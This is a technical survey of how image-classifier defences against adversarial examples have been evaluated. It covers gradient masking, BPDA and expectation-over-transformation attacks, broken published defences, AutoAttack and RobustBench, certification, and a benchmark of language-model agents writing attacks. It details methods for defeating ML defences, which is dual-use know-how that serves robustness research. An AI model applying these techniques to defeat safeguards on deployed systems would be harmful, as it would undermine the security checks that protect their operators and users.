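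Optimality depends on the other attacks in the benchmark, so adding a better attack would lower the scores of the existing ones. Some of the low scores also look wrong. In the L2 test on the undefended network, the TorchAttacks version of APGD succeeded on 5.2% of the test images, roughly the share that such a network misclassifies without any attack. The formula should therefore give an optimality close to zero, but the published figure is 66.2%. The paper also reports 815 experiments, but the ones it lists add up to 650. These problems affect the bottom of the ranking more than the top, where success rates and optimality agree.

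Several libraries also contained programming errors, including attacks that crashed on certain images. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that such faults could matter outside research, because the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. Testing with a badly implemented attack could make an unsafe system appear to meet those requirements.

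### L1 attacks with a limit on each value

An L1 budget limits the total change to an image but lets the attacker concentrate it on a few colour values. To test whether attacks need that freedom, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat kept the L1 budget fixed and also capped the change to any single colour value (*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, October 2026).

The main L1 budget in these CIFAR-10 experiments was 4, a third of the usual 12. An attacker can use all of it by moving four values from one end of the scale to the other, but if each value can change by at most 16/255, using the full budget requires changing at least 64 values.

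Three attacks were run against two undefended networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, 18 combinations in all. In every combination, the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate with a cap of 32/255 or less, and the median share kept was 97%. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, for example, APGD succeeded on 96.0% of the correctly classified images without a cap and on 92.7% with a cap of 16/255.

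The attacks worked much better when they applied the cap during the search. When the researchers ran APGD without a cap and clipped the finished changes to 16/255, it succeeded on only 46.7% of images, 45 percentage points less than with the cap applied throughout. For another attack, FMN, the difference was 88 points. Clipping discards the part of a change that exceeds the cap, while a search under the cap can compensate by changing other colour values.

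The undefended ImageNet networks gave the same general result, often with even tighter caps. APGD kept 95% of its success at 4/255 on both, compared with 16/255 and 8/255 on the two CIFAR-10 networks. Larger images give an attacker more places to put small changes, but image size can't be the whole reason, because APGD kept its full success rate at 2/255 on one CIFAR-100 network, and CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images.

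Defended networks varied much more. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on L1 changes, APGD still met the 95% threshold with a cap of 32/255. Against CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained on L-infinity changes, it fell below the threshold at every cap tested. This is plausible because those networks had learned to withstand small changes everywhere, so large isolated changes are an easier way to fool them. SLIDE, the third attack, kept its success rate on the same ImageNet network with a cap of 4/255, but its uncapped rate was only 6.0%, compared with 20.8% for APGD, so it had little room to fall.

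The study compares each attack with its own uncapped result, so its findings depend on how well the uncapped search worked. On CIFAR-10, running APGD from five starts instead of one raised its uncapped success rate from 95.6% to 98.1%. On an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of 800 images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Any change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so a perfect uncapped search would have succeeded at least as often. The uncapped attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 122 images, and a robust accuracy based on it would have been more than 15 points too high.

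## Why measured robustness was often too high, and how testing was standardised

PGD and other white-box attacks depend on gradients. Some defences make those gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking. The attack then finds few errors, so the robust accuracy looks high even if the model is easy to fool. This happened so often with published CIFAR-10 defences that the field adopted a standard test and rules about which models it suits.

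### How a defence can hide the gradient

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the classifier. A value of 117 becomes 112, and so does every other whole number from 105 to 119. A tiny change to any of the image's 3,072 values has no effect on the scores, so every gradient is zero. PGD moves each value according to the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image stays where it started. The measured robust accuracy is then about the same as the clean accuracy.

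The rounding may have made the model easier to fool. If an attacker raises a value from 117 to 121, it rounds to 128 instead of 112, so a change of 4 steps reaches the classifier as a change of 16. With a budget of 8, the attacker can do this to nearly every value in the image.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence can spoil the gradient. Rounding and similar operations leave it zero, missing or wrong. Random operations make it different each time. Very long computations, such as repeatedly running a network to clean up the image, can make it vanish or grow without limit.

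### Approximating and averaging gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's remedy for rounding is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attack runs the defence as it is to get the scores, but when it works back to the gradient, it replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding changes each value only a little, so the replacement can simply be "leave the value alone". If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ the classifier, the approximation is

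$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

In the example, the attack calculates the classifier's gradient at 112 and applies it to the original value of 117. If the gradient points towards a higher value, the attack raises 117 in steps of 2, first to 119, which still rounds to 112, and then to 121, which rounds to 128. The gradient is only approximate, so the attack usually needs more steps.

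The replacement should be used only to calculate the gradient. An attack that also leaves out the rounding when computing the scores is attacking a different, undefended model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using the replacement for both calculations worked far less well against one defence and not at all against another.

For random defences, the remedy is to average the gradient over several runs, a method called expectation over transformation, or EOT:

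$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big] \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x),$$

where each $r_i$ is a separate random draw. Suppose five draws give gradients of 3, −4, 2, 3 and 1 for one colour value. An attack that used only the second draw would move the value the wrong way, but the average is 1, which has the right sign.

An attacker can also ignore the network's own gradient and estimate one by comparing the network's outputs on nearby images. In the rounding example, comparing the values 113 and 125 would reveal an effect that the exact gradient at 117 misses.

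### Signs of a failed attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest gradient masking:

- A one-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
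- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

All five are signs of a poor search. If a black-box attack wins, for example, the white-box search must have missed something.

Researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs don't cover every case, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network. The original paper already included a warning that the list might be incomplete. Although any one of the signs is good evidence that an evaluation went wrong, their absence is much weaker evidence that it was sound.

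### Two rounds of re-testing

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were adversarial training, as developed by Mądry and colleagues, and a closely related method. Six of the nine papers used CIFAR-10.

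Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen newer defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. In 2017, almost no defence papers had used adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But many researchers had reused an attack designed to beat an earlier defence, without working out what would beat their own.

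The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, with L-infinity budgets. The first three rows come from the 2018 study and the rest from the 2020 study.

| Defence | Budget | Published robust accuracy | After re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
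| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

Thermometer encoding is similar to the rounding example. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. In the original evaluation, the adversarially trained network was 80% accurate under the white-box attack but only 67% accurate on adversarial examples made for a different network, which is one of the warning signs. BPDA later reduced the network's accuracy to 30%. In the same study, adversarial training without the encoding reached 47%.

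The encoding and k-winners-take-all both made adversarial training worse by interfering with its search for adversarial examples. The training fails if that search is poor. K-winners-take-all keeps the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps between plateaus and the gradient describes only the plateau that the image is on. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations at each step.

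The paper on error-correcting codes, a method that combines many small classifiers, reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn every image uniform grey, so no classifier can be right on more than a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images. The attack must therefore have failed, yet the paper presented the falling accuracy as evidence against gradient masking. The attack failed because a chain of logarithms and exponentials that should have cancelled out produced rounding errors in the gradient. Removing these operations and using a better loss function brought accuracy below 20%, and repeatedly targeting each of the nine wrong classes brought it below 5%.

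Ensemble diversity trains several networks to assign different probabilities to the incorrect classes. It doesn't mask gradients in any obvious way, and Tramèr and colleagues broke it mostly by running standard attacks properly.

| Attack on the ensemble | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, with ten small steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
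| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

The original step size was a tenth of the budget, so a colour value that started at the bottom of its permitted range could get no further than the middle in ten steps.

Mixup inference is a defence that blends each image with several others and averages the scores. It seemed to add about 15 points to the accuracy of an adversarially trained network, which was 42.5% under attack without the blending. The original adaptive attack averaged several adversarial images, each made separately by an attack that ignored the blending. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack, the gain shrank to 1.4 points. They think more attempts would have reduced it further.

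Some of the thirteen defences try to detect adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. One of these adds noise to an image and flags it if the network's scores change unusually. Its paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. PGD tends to produce images on which the network is abnormally confident, and these are easy to flag. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. Once their attack also accounted for the added noise, it fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the images.

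The two studies show that a published robustness figure meant little if only the defence's designers had tested it, because a single attack they missed could show that the figure was too high. The studies don't show that the ideas behind these defences are worthless, and Tramèr and colleagues say explicitly that some versions might still help.

### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since each defence needs its own analysis. That makes careful testing slow and dependent on a few experts. AutoAttack, which appeared the same year, is an easier alternative that runs the same four attacks on every model.

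Two of the four are versions of APGD, the form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. One of them raises the usual loss, called cross-entropy. The other raises the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. For raw scores $z$, with $z_{(1)}$ the highest and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest, this loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} .$$

Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 6.0 for cat, 4.5 for dog and 3.0 for deer, with every other class lower. The DLR loss is −1.5/3.0, or −0.5. If the network multiplies all its scores by 100, its predictions and the DLR loss stay the same. The cross-entropy loss changes, because the probability of "dog" falls to about $e^{-150}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient then become zero, so an attack that uses them gets stuck, and the network could look robust just because its scores are large.

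One of the thirteen defences from 2020, which replaced the usual training loss, had a similar problem. Its highest class score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. When Tramèr and colleagues divided the scores by a constant, which should have made no difference, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 24% to 18%. An attack with a loss suited to the defence reduced accuracy to under 0.5%.

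The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary into a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that changes the colours of randomly placed squares and keeps a change if it reduces the true class's lead over the other classes. Because Square Attack uses no gradients, it gives AutoAttack some chance against models that mask theirs.

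AutoAttack needs no tuning, because the user chooses only the norm and the budget. This makes testing fairer as well as easier, since researchers testing their own defence have little reason to keep looking for a step size that makes it fail. The attacks run one after another, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones.

Croce and colleagues report that a full test of one large CIFAR-10 model took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor. Four runs with different random choices gave almost identical results, with a standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points. Testing weak models takes less time because few images remain for the later attacks.

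The researchers who introduced AutoAttack ran it on dozens of published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for almost all of them. Many well-tested defences lost only a few points. On the 2021 version of the RobustBench leaderboard, the TRADES network scores 53.08%, down from a published 56.61%, and Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04%, down from 47.04% when the white-box challenge opened in 2017.

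Other defences had almost no robustness. Three models near the bottom of the same leaderboard have robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28% and 0.26%. All three are at least 89% accurate on clean images, and two come from papers that had appeared at major conferences. An undefended network on the same list is 94.78% accurate on clean images and 0.0% accurate under attack. The L2 leaderboard had no defences that failed this badly.

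### What RobustBench admits

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack and restricts which ones it lists, to keep out defences that make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust.

| A listed model must | Reason |
|---|---|
| generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image | Gradient attacks fail without them, black-box attacks are usually weaker, and BPDA needs a replacement function chosen for each defence |
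| give the same output every time for the same image | Randomness disrupts attacks, and averaging over it doesn't always fix this |
| not run an optimisation loop while classifying | Calculating gradients through the loop is very difficult or very expensive, so each defence tends to need its own attack |

When a defence uses randomness, its robust accuracy also depends on how many tries the evaluator allows and how many of them must succeed. One defence in the 2020 study randomly misclassified the same unaltered image about 5% to 10% of the time. At a rate of 5%, an attacker who submitted that image 20 times would get at least one wrong answer with a probability of $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The 2018 study tested stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of a network. At a budget of 0.031, its robust accuracy was 0% by the ordinary count, but up to 10% if the attack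 had to succeed ten times out of ten.

The organisers run AutoAttack themselves and ask for each model's weights and a public paper. If the weights aren't available, they mark the entry as unverified. They also list any lower score obtained with another attack, so a strong adaptive attack can still change the ranking. The two scores often differ very little. The top model in 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% when its developers added another attack.

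Earlier projects had tried to solve the same problem. RobustML collected robustness claims and relied entirely on volunteers to attack them, but too few did. DEEPSEC tested many combinations of attacks and defences but averaged the results over the attacks, so a defence could fail completely against one attack and still score well.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions could steer researchers away from some kinds of defence, and they plan to relax the restrictions once reliable standard tests exist. That drawback seems acceptable for a ranking, as long as readers don't take a defence's absence from the list as evidence that it fails.

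### Where the standard test falls short

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for a model that meets all three restrictions. The paper on k-winners-take-all reported 52.4% robust accuracy for one of its networks. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack, which ran after the white-box attacks, accounted for more than ten points of the drop. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%, and the leaderboard later listed 7.15%. Even that may be too high, because Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a different network with the same defence.

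AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack, run after the white-box attacks, lowers the score by more than 0.2 points (20 of 10,000 images). In the 2021 leaderboard, only the k-winners-take-all model had triggered it. The warning can miss a defence that hinders both the white-box attacks and Square Attack, because Square Attack then finds nothing extra. Researchers may also, deliberately or accidentally, design defences that do well against AutoAttack's four attacks in particular. This is partly why Croce and colleagues ask for adaptive attacks from outsiders.

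Purification defences fall outside the rules. They try to clean an image before classifying it, usually with a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary images look like. Many run that model repeatedly, and some add random noise at each stage, so a single defence can break two restrictions.

PixelDefend, an early example, searched near each image for a version with higher probability under its generative model. Its designers thought it impractical to attack the purification step and classifier together, because the calculation was long and its gradients vanished. BPDA avoided this by computing gradients as if purification left the image unchanged, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

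Later purifiers use more powerful generative models, including diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many small steps. A full attack on these steps takes much more computation, but that alone doesn't make the defence robust. According to the 2018 study, if two defences are equally robust, one is not more secure just because it takes ten times as long to attack. An AutoAttack score for a purifier is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator has also attacked the whole process, including its randomness.

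### Proofs of robustness

Certification replaces the attack with a proof, so a weak search can't inflate the result. Suppose a very simple classifier has two inputs, and the lead of "cat" over "dog" is $2x_1-3x_2$. If each input can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the lead can fall by at most

$$2\varepsilon+3\varepsilon=5\varepsilon .$$

With a budget of 0.031, this is 0.155, so an image with a lead of 0.2 is certain to keep its label. No attack is needed to show this.

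One common way to certify a network's robustness is to work out a range of possible values for each layer in turn, but these ranges are often too wide. Suppose two parts of a network both copy the input $x$, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero. But a method that tracks only the range of each part, from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$, gives the difference a range of $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$. Such errors build up over the layers, and the method then fails to certify images whose classification no attack within $\varepsilon$ could change.

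Researchers can narrow the gap between certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and the score under attack by training a network so that its ranges stay tight, but this usually lowers accuracy. The 2021 leaderboard includes a five-layer network trained this way for L-infinity changes. It was 44.73% accurate on clean images and 32.64% under attack, which is an upper limit on its certified accuracy. The best model on that list, which had no certificate, scored 66.56% under attack. The certified network was also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of certification.

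Other methods prove robustness by adding random noise to many copies of an image and taking the most common prediction. RobustBench's rules exclude these classifiers because they are randomised, even though their robustness has a mathematical basis.

### Automating the adaptive attack

Once language models could write and run code, it became practical to ask whether adaptive attacks need an expert. Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025). They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and tried to run them. Most still didn't work after a few hours of effort, often because they depended on outdated software. The final set had 51 implementations from 46 papers, covering CIFAR-10 and other image datasets. Another 24 implementations came from a Google self-study course that rewrites known defences in simple, readable code.

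A language-model agent received the code for each defence and 1,000 images to alter. The perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 was 8/255. An attack counted as a success if it reduced accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy. The agent had four stages to work through: run the defence correctly, get a gradient from it, try a one-step attack, and extend that attack to many steps.

| Stage completed, out of 51 research defences | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
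|---|---|---|
| Defence runs correctly | 15 | 31 |
| Gradient available | 12 | 22 |
| One-step attack works | 8 | 13 |
| Many-step attack works | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best agent on research code, breaking 11 of 51 defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the simplified defences, breaking 18 of 24, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13. Some captions in the paper give other totals for the research defences, including 14, which seems to be the number broken by at least one agent.

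Messy code was the main obstacle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to get 20 of the 51 defences running in a usable form, and no agent broke any of the 16 that used an old version of the TensorFlow library. When the agents got a gradient, they sometimes failed to detect that it was useless. One agent wrote a replacement gradient that only added up the pixels.

The success rate of 11 in 51 also understates what the agents did, because some of the defences are robust enough that no agent could be expected to break them by this standard. The set includes TRADES, which had a clean accuracy of 85.4% in these tests, so a successful attack would have to bring its accuracy below half of that, 42.7%. After years of attacks by experts, its leaderboard score is still 53.08%. At least three other adversarially trained models in the set have leaderboard scores well above half their clean accuracy.

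An agent's failure to break a defence is poor evidence that the defence works. The best agent left the error-correcting-code defence 62.9% accurate, while Tramèr and colleagues had brought it below 5% at nearly the same budget. No agent produced a valid result for the defence whose scores were near −200, which Tramèr and colleagues had also broken. The agents did much better on k-winners-take-all, where one cut accuracy from 85.0% to 2.0%.

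Results for defences with less testing need the same caution. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a 2024 defence that combines predictions made at several image scales, was still 83.7% accurate after the only recorded attack, down from 85.2%. A 2021 purifier based on a score-based generative model, a close relative of diffusion models, lost no accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced another 2021 purifier's accuracy from 86.5% to 6.4%, so purification as such didn't stop the agents. The scores were more likely high because the agents never found a useful gradient.

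All these figures come from models available in early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what newer agents can do. Carlini and colleagues considered whether the agents might have seen published attacks on some of the defences during training, but found that even giving an agent the attack paper didn't help much. A more capable agent could make better use of such a paper, so a higher score on the same 51 defences might partly reflect attacks that people had already worked out.

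## Leaderboard scores and images that no longer show their class

On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack has risen from 44.04%, for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, to 75.28%. Sven Gowal and colleagues reached 65.87% in 2020, Zekai Wang and colleagues 70.69% in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues 73.71% in 2024. Sajjad Amini and colleagues reached 75.28% later that year by applying a method called MeanSparse to the same kind of network.

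| Year | Work | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% | Adversarial training with a multi-step attack |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 65.87% | Better training, extra photographs, larger network |
| 2023 | Zekai Wang and colleagues | 70.69% | Images from a better generator |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | More generated images, more computation |
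| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 75.28% | Small internal signals removed after training |

### Training methods and extra photographs

The gain of nearly 22 points between 2017 and 2020 had several causes. In RobustBench's table from late 2020, Mądry and colleagues' entry is a WideResNet-34-10, a common design with 34 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic version. Another network of that design, also trained only on CIFAR-10's photographs, scored 56.17%. Since network size and data were the same, about 12 points of the gain came from better training methods.

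Gowal and colleagues used a much larger network with 70 layers. Without extra images, it scored 57.14%, only 0.3 points more than the best 34-layer network trained without them. Training the same design with extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images raised the score by 8.7 points, to 65.87%.

Extra images help because adversarial training overfits badly on 50,000 photographs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, 2026) traced much of the problem to the hardest training images. They ranked the images by how often networks misclassified them during training, then tracked accuracy on the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest. After a scheduled cut in the learning rate, the adversarially trained network began to classify the hard images correctly under attack, just as its robust accuracy on the test set started to fall quickly. Its accuracy on the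 easy images stayed flat. A network trained without adversarial examples lost very little test accuracy at that stage.

Suppose an easy image lies 10 units from the boundary between two classes and a hard one lies 5 units from it. An attack that moves each image 8 units toward the boundary leaves the easy one 2 units on the correct side and puts the hard one 3 units on the wrong side. The network can then fit the hard image only by bending the boundary around it, which doesn't help it classify new images. Lee and colleagues found that the effect grew with the training budget. Leaving out the hard images raised test accuracy under attack by more than it raised clean accuracy in ordinary training.

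### Generated images

A network is less likely to memorise images that are rarely repeated during training. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10's training photographs can generate any number of new images of a requested class, so training needs less repetition. Zekai Wang and colleagues used up to 50 million such images.

The quality of these pictures also matters, and researchers usually measure it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of another network's activations on generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match. One of Bartoldson and colleagues' generators had an FID of 35.54 when it built each image in 5 steps and 1.82 when it used 20. Their best generator reached 1.65.

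They also trained one network on generated pictures alone. It was 93.27% accurate on clean images and 71.7% accurate under attack, about a point above Zekai Wang and colleagues' network, which had also trained on real photographs. This is surprising because the generators had learned about the ten classes only from the same 50,000 photographs. Changes to the network's design have mattered less at this level. In 2023, Shengyun Peng and colleagues modified Wang and colleagues' network and raised its accuracy under attack by 0.38 points, to 71.07%.

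### A scaling law for robustness

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a network's loss falls as the network and its training data grow. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E .$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. The loss is the TRADES loss on test images, which combines mistakes on clean images with changes in the network's output under attack.

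For images of perfect quality (an FID of zero), the fit gives $A=6.69$, $B=9.89$, $\alpha=0.24$, $\beta=0.23$ and $E=0.48$. Poorer images raise $E$ and lower $B$. At an FID of 1.65, $B$ is about 7.5 and $E$ about 0.56. The best model has 366 million weights and saw 500 million images, counting repeats, so the formula gives

$$L\approx\frac{6.69}{(3.66\times10^{8})^{0.24}}+\frac{7.5}{(5\times10^{8})^{0.23}}+0.56\approx0.06+0.08+0.56=0.70 .$$

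A second fit, $\text{accuracy}\approx1.2575-0.7496\,L$, converts loss to accuracy. With the unrounded loss, it gives about 73.7% under a 40-step PGD attack. Scores under that attack are about a point higher than under AutoAttack, so the formula's prediction was about a point too low. One possible reason is that one in eight training images was a real photograph, which improved the data.

According to the law, a network and its training set should grow at roughly the same rate. Zekai Wang and colleagues' network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and reached 71.59%. Reaching 73.71% took more computation.

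By the same formula, ten times as much computation would add about 2.4 points to the best model's score, and another tenfold increase would add only about 1.8 more.

### The plateau near 90%

If $N$ and $D$ grow without limit, only $E$ remains. With $E=0.48$, the predicted accuracy is 89.8%, the source of Bartoldson and colleagues' plateau "near 90%". This prediction assumes a perfect image generator. Their other estimates of $E$ give lower limits under the same conversion.

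| Assumption | Remaining loss | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect generator, main formula | 0.48 | 90% |
| Perfect generator, alternative formula | 0.52 | 87% |
| Best existing generator, main formula | 0.56 | 84% |

Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy on attacked images at about 90%, and estimate that matching it would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 700 million times the computation used for their best model, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors they considered. The formula allocates this computation to training a network of around 3 trillion weights on about 45 trillion images, all of perfect quality.

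An estimate that far outside the data can show that current methods won't get there by scaling up, but little else. The linear fit between loss and accuracy can't hold all the way to zero loss, because it predicts 126% accuracy there. The networks also trained with softened labels, which teach them to give the right class a probability of about 90% instead of 100%. Even a network that classified every image correctly would therefore have a loss of around 0.1, so a remaining loss of 0.48 doesn't by itself prove that some images are impossible to classify.

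The law also describes one family of networks and one training recipe. A better recipe could follow a different curve, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient training algorithms and better designs.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse is an example of a gain that the law doesn't cover, because it needs no further adversarial training. It adds a step after the activation functions of a finished network. For each internal signal $a$ with average value $\mu$ over the training images, the step replaces small departures from the average with the average itself:

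$$a' = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le T\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the average is 0.5 and the threshold $T$ is 0.2, a signal of 0.6 becomes 0.5, while a signal of 0.9 stays the same. The idea is that small departures from the average carry little information about the class but give an attacker many signals to manipulate. On Bartoldson and colleagues' design, this method lowered clean accuracy from 93.68% to 93.60% and raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. According to the scaling law, achieving the same gain through extra training would have taken about four times as much computation.

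The flat part of the function is a reason for caution. When a signal is inside the threshold, a tiny change in the image doesn't change the function's output, so the gradient there is zero, as with the rounding defences that earlier attacks broke. Large signals still pass through, so the network as a whole keeps a usable gradient, and AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients. But a test designed for MeanSparse would let gradients pass through the flat part as if it weren't there, and it would be more convincing if outsiders ran it.

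*VanillaBench*, the July 2026 survey that lists 75.28% as the highest score, copies its robust accuracies from RobustBench, so it isn't an independent test. Some of its figure captions also contradict its text, giving 64% as the top of the CIFAR-10 range. Wang evaluated a MeanSparse network in 2026, but on ImageNet and with a reduced version of AutoAttack.

The gain may not carry over to other datasets, either. MeanSparse reported an improvement from 59.56% to 59.64% on the leading ImageNet model of the time.

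### Higher claims since 2024

The newest RobustBench model in *VanillaBench*'s survey dates from 2024, so no listed model had passed 75.28% by the middle of 2026. Scores above 80% have since been reported for some purification defences, but the leaderboard's rules exclude such defences, and a score without a stated norm and budget can't be compared with 75.28%.

A robustness score that is not listed on the leaderboard can fall a long way. The best agent in AutoAdvExBench hardly weakened the defence *Ensemble everything everywhere*, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) had already used standard adaptive techniques to cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% at 8/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues blamed the high original score on severe gradient masking, caused by the defence's randomness and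 the way it combines predictions. Attacks on the defence produced changes that looked to people like the target class, which researchers often take as a sign of real robustness.

Zhang and colleagues also had to correct an earlier version of their own work, in which a bug let the attack make changes ten times larger than the limit. A low robust accuracy therefore needs checking as well.

### How much chance there is in a score

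The 10,000 test images are a sample of the pictures that could have been in the test set. If a model's true robust accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its score on $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0043,$$

or 0.43 percentage points.

If two models had scores near 75% on two separate sets of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.61 points. But leaderboard models all face the same photographs. When two models both get an image right, or both get it wrong, that image has no effect on the difference between them. Only the images on which they disagree count. If the first model alone is right on $b$ images and the second alone on $c$, the difference and its approximate standard error are

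$$\frac{b-c}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

Peng and colleagues' gain over Zekai Wang and colleagues is 38 images. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of images, that difference would be well within the noise. Because they were tested on the same images, whether it is noise depends on how many images only one of the models gets right.

| Images on which the two models disagree | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
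|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 points | 3.8 |
| 400 | 0.20 points | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 points | 1.2 |

The number of disagreements can't be calculated from the two totals, but anyone with both models' weights can count them. MeanSparse's gain of 157 images is easier to judge, because it would be about 2.5 standard errors even if the two scores came from separate sets of images. On the same images it is probably far more, since the networks are nearly identical.

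The same method works for comparing attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new attack that changes only a few pixels with an older set of attacks called sAA in 13 CIFAR-10 tests. The new attack broke 455 images that sAA missed, and sAA broke 263 that the new attack missed. The difference of 192 is over seven times its standard error of about 27, but it amounts to less than 1.5 points of robust accuracy. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because many of the photographs appear in several tests.

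Wang tested on a fixed quarter of the test set (2,500 images), which doubles the standard error to about 0.87 points, and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. The scores are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. Wang attributes this to the lighter test, but a slightly easier sample of images could also produce a gap of that size. Either cause would raise the scores of all the models in the paper, so comparing them with each other is safer than comparing them with the leaderboard.

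None of these calculations accounts for random variation between training runs. Training the same network again from a different random start would also change the score.

### What robustness takes away from clean accuracy

The robust models that *VanillaBench* lists in the main CIFAR-10 track average 87.49% clean accuracy, about 12 points below the best ordinary model's 99.50%. The average gap for the ten most robust models is 5.85 points. The largest gap is 54.77 points, for a network with 44.73% clean accuracy, the same as the small certified network on the 2021 leaderboard.

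Part of the gap exists only because the best ordinary models have newer designs. When *VanillaBench* matches each robust model to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the average gap shrinks to 7.59 points. These matches are rough. For example, the survey uses the 95.34% accuracy of a much smaller network in place of the popular 70-layer one's, and the ordinary networks didn't have millions of generated images to learn from.

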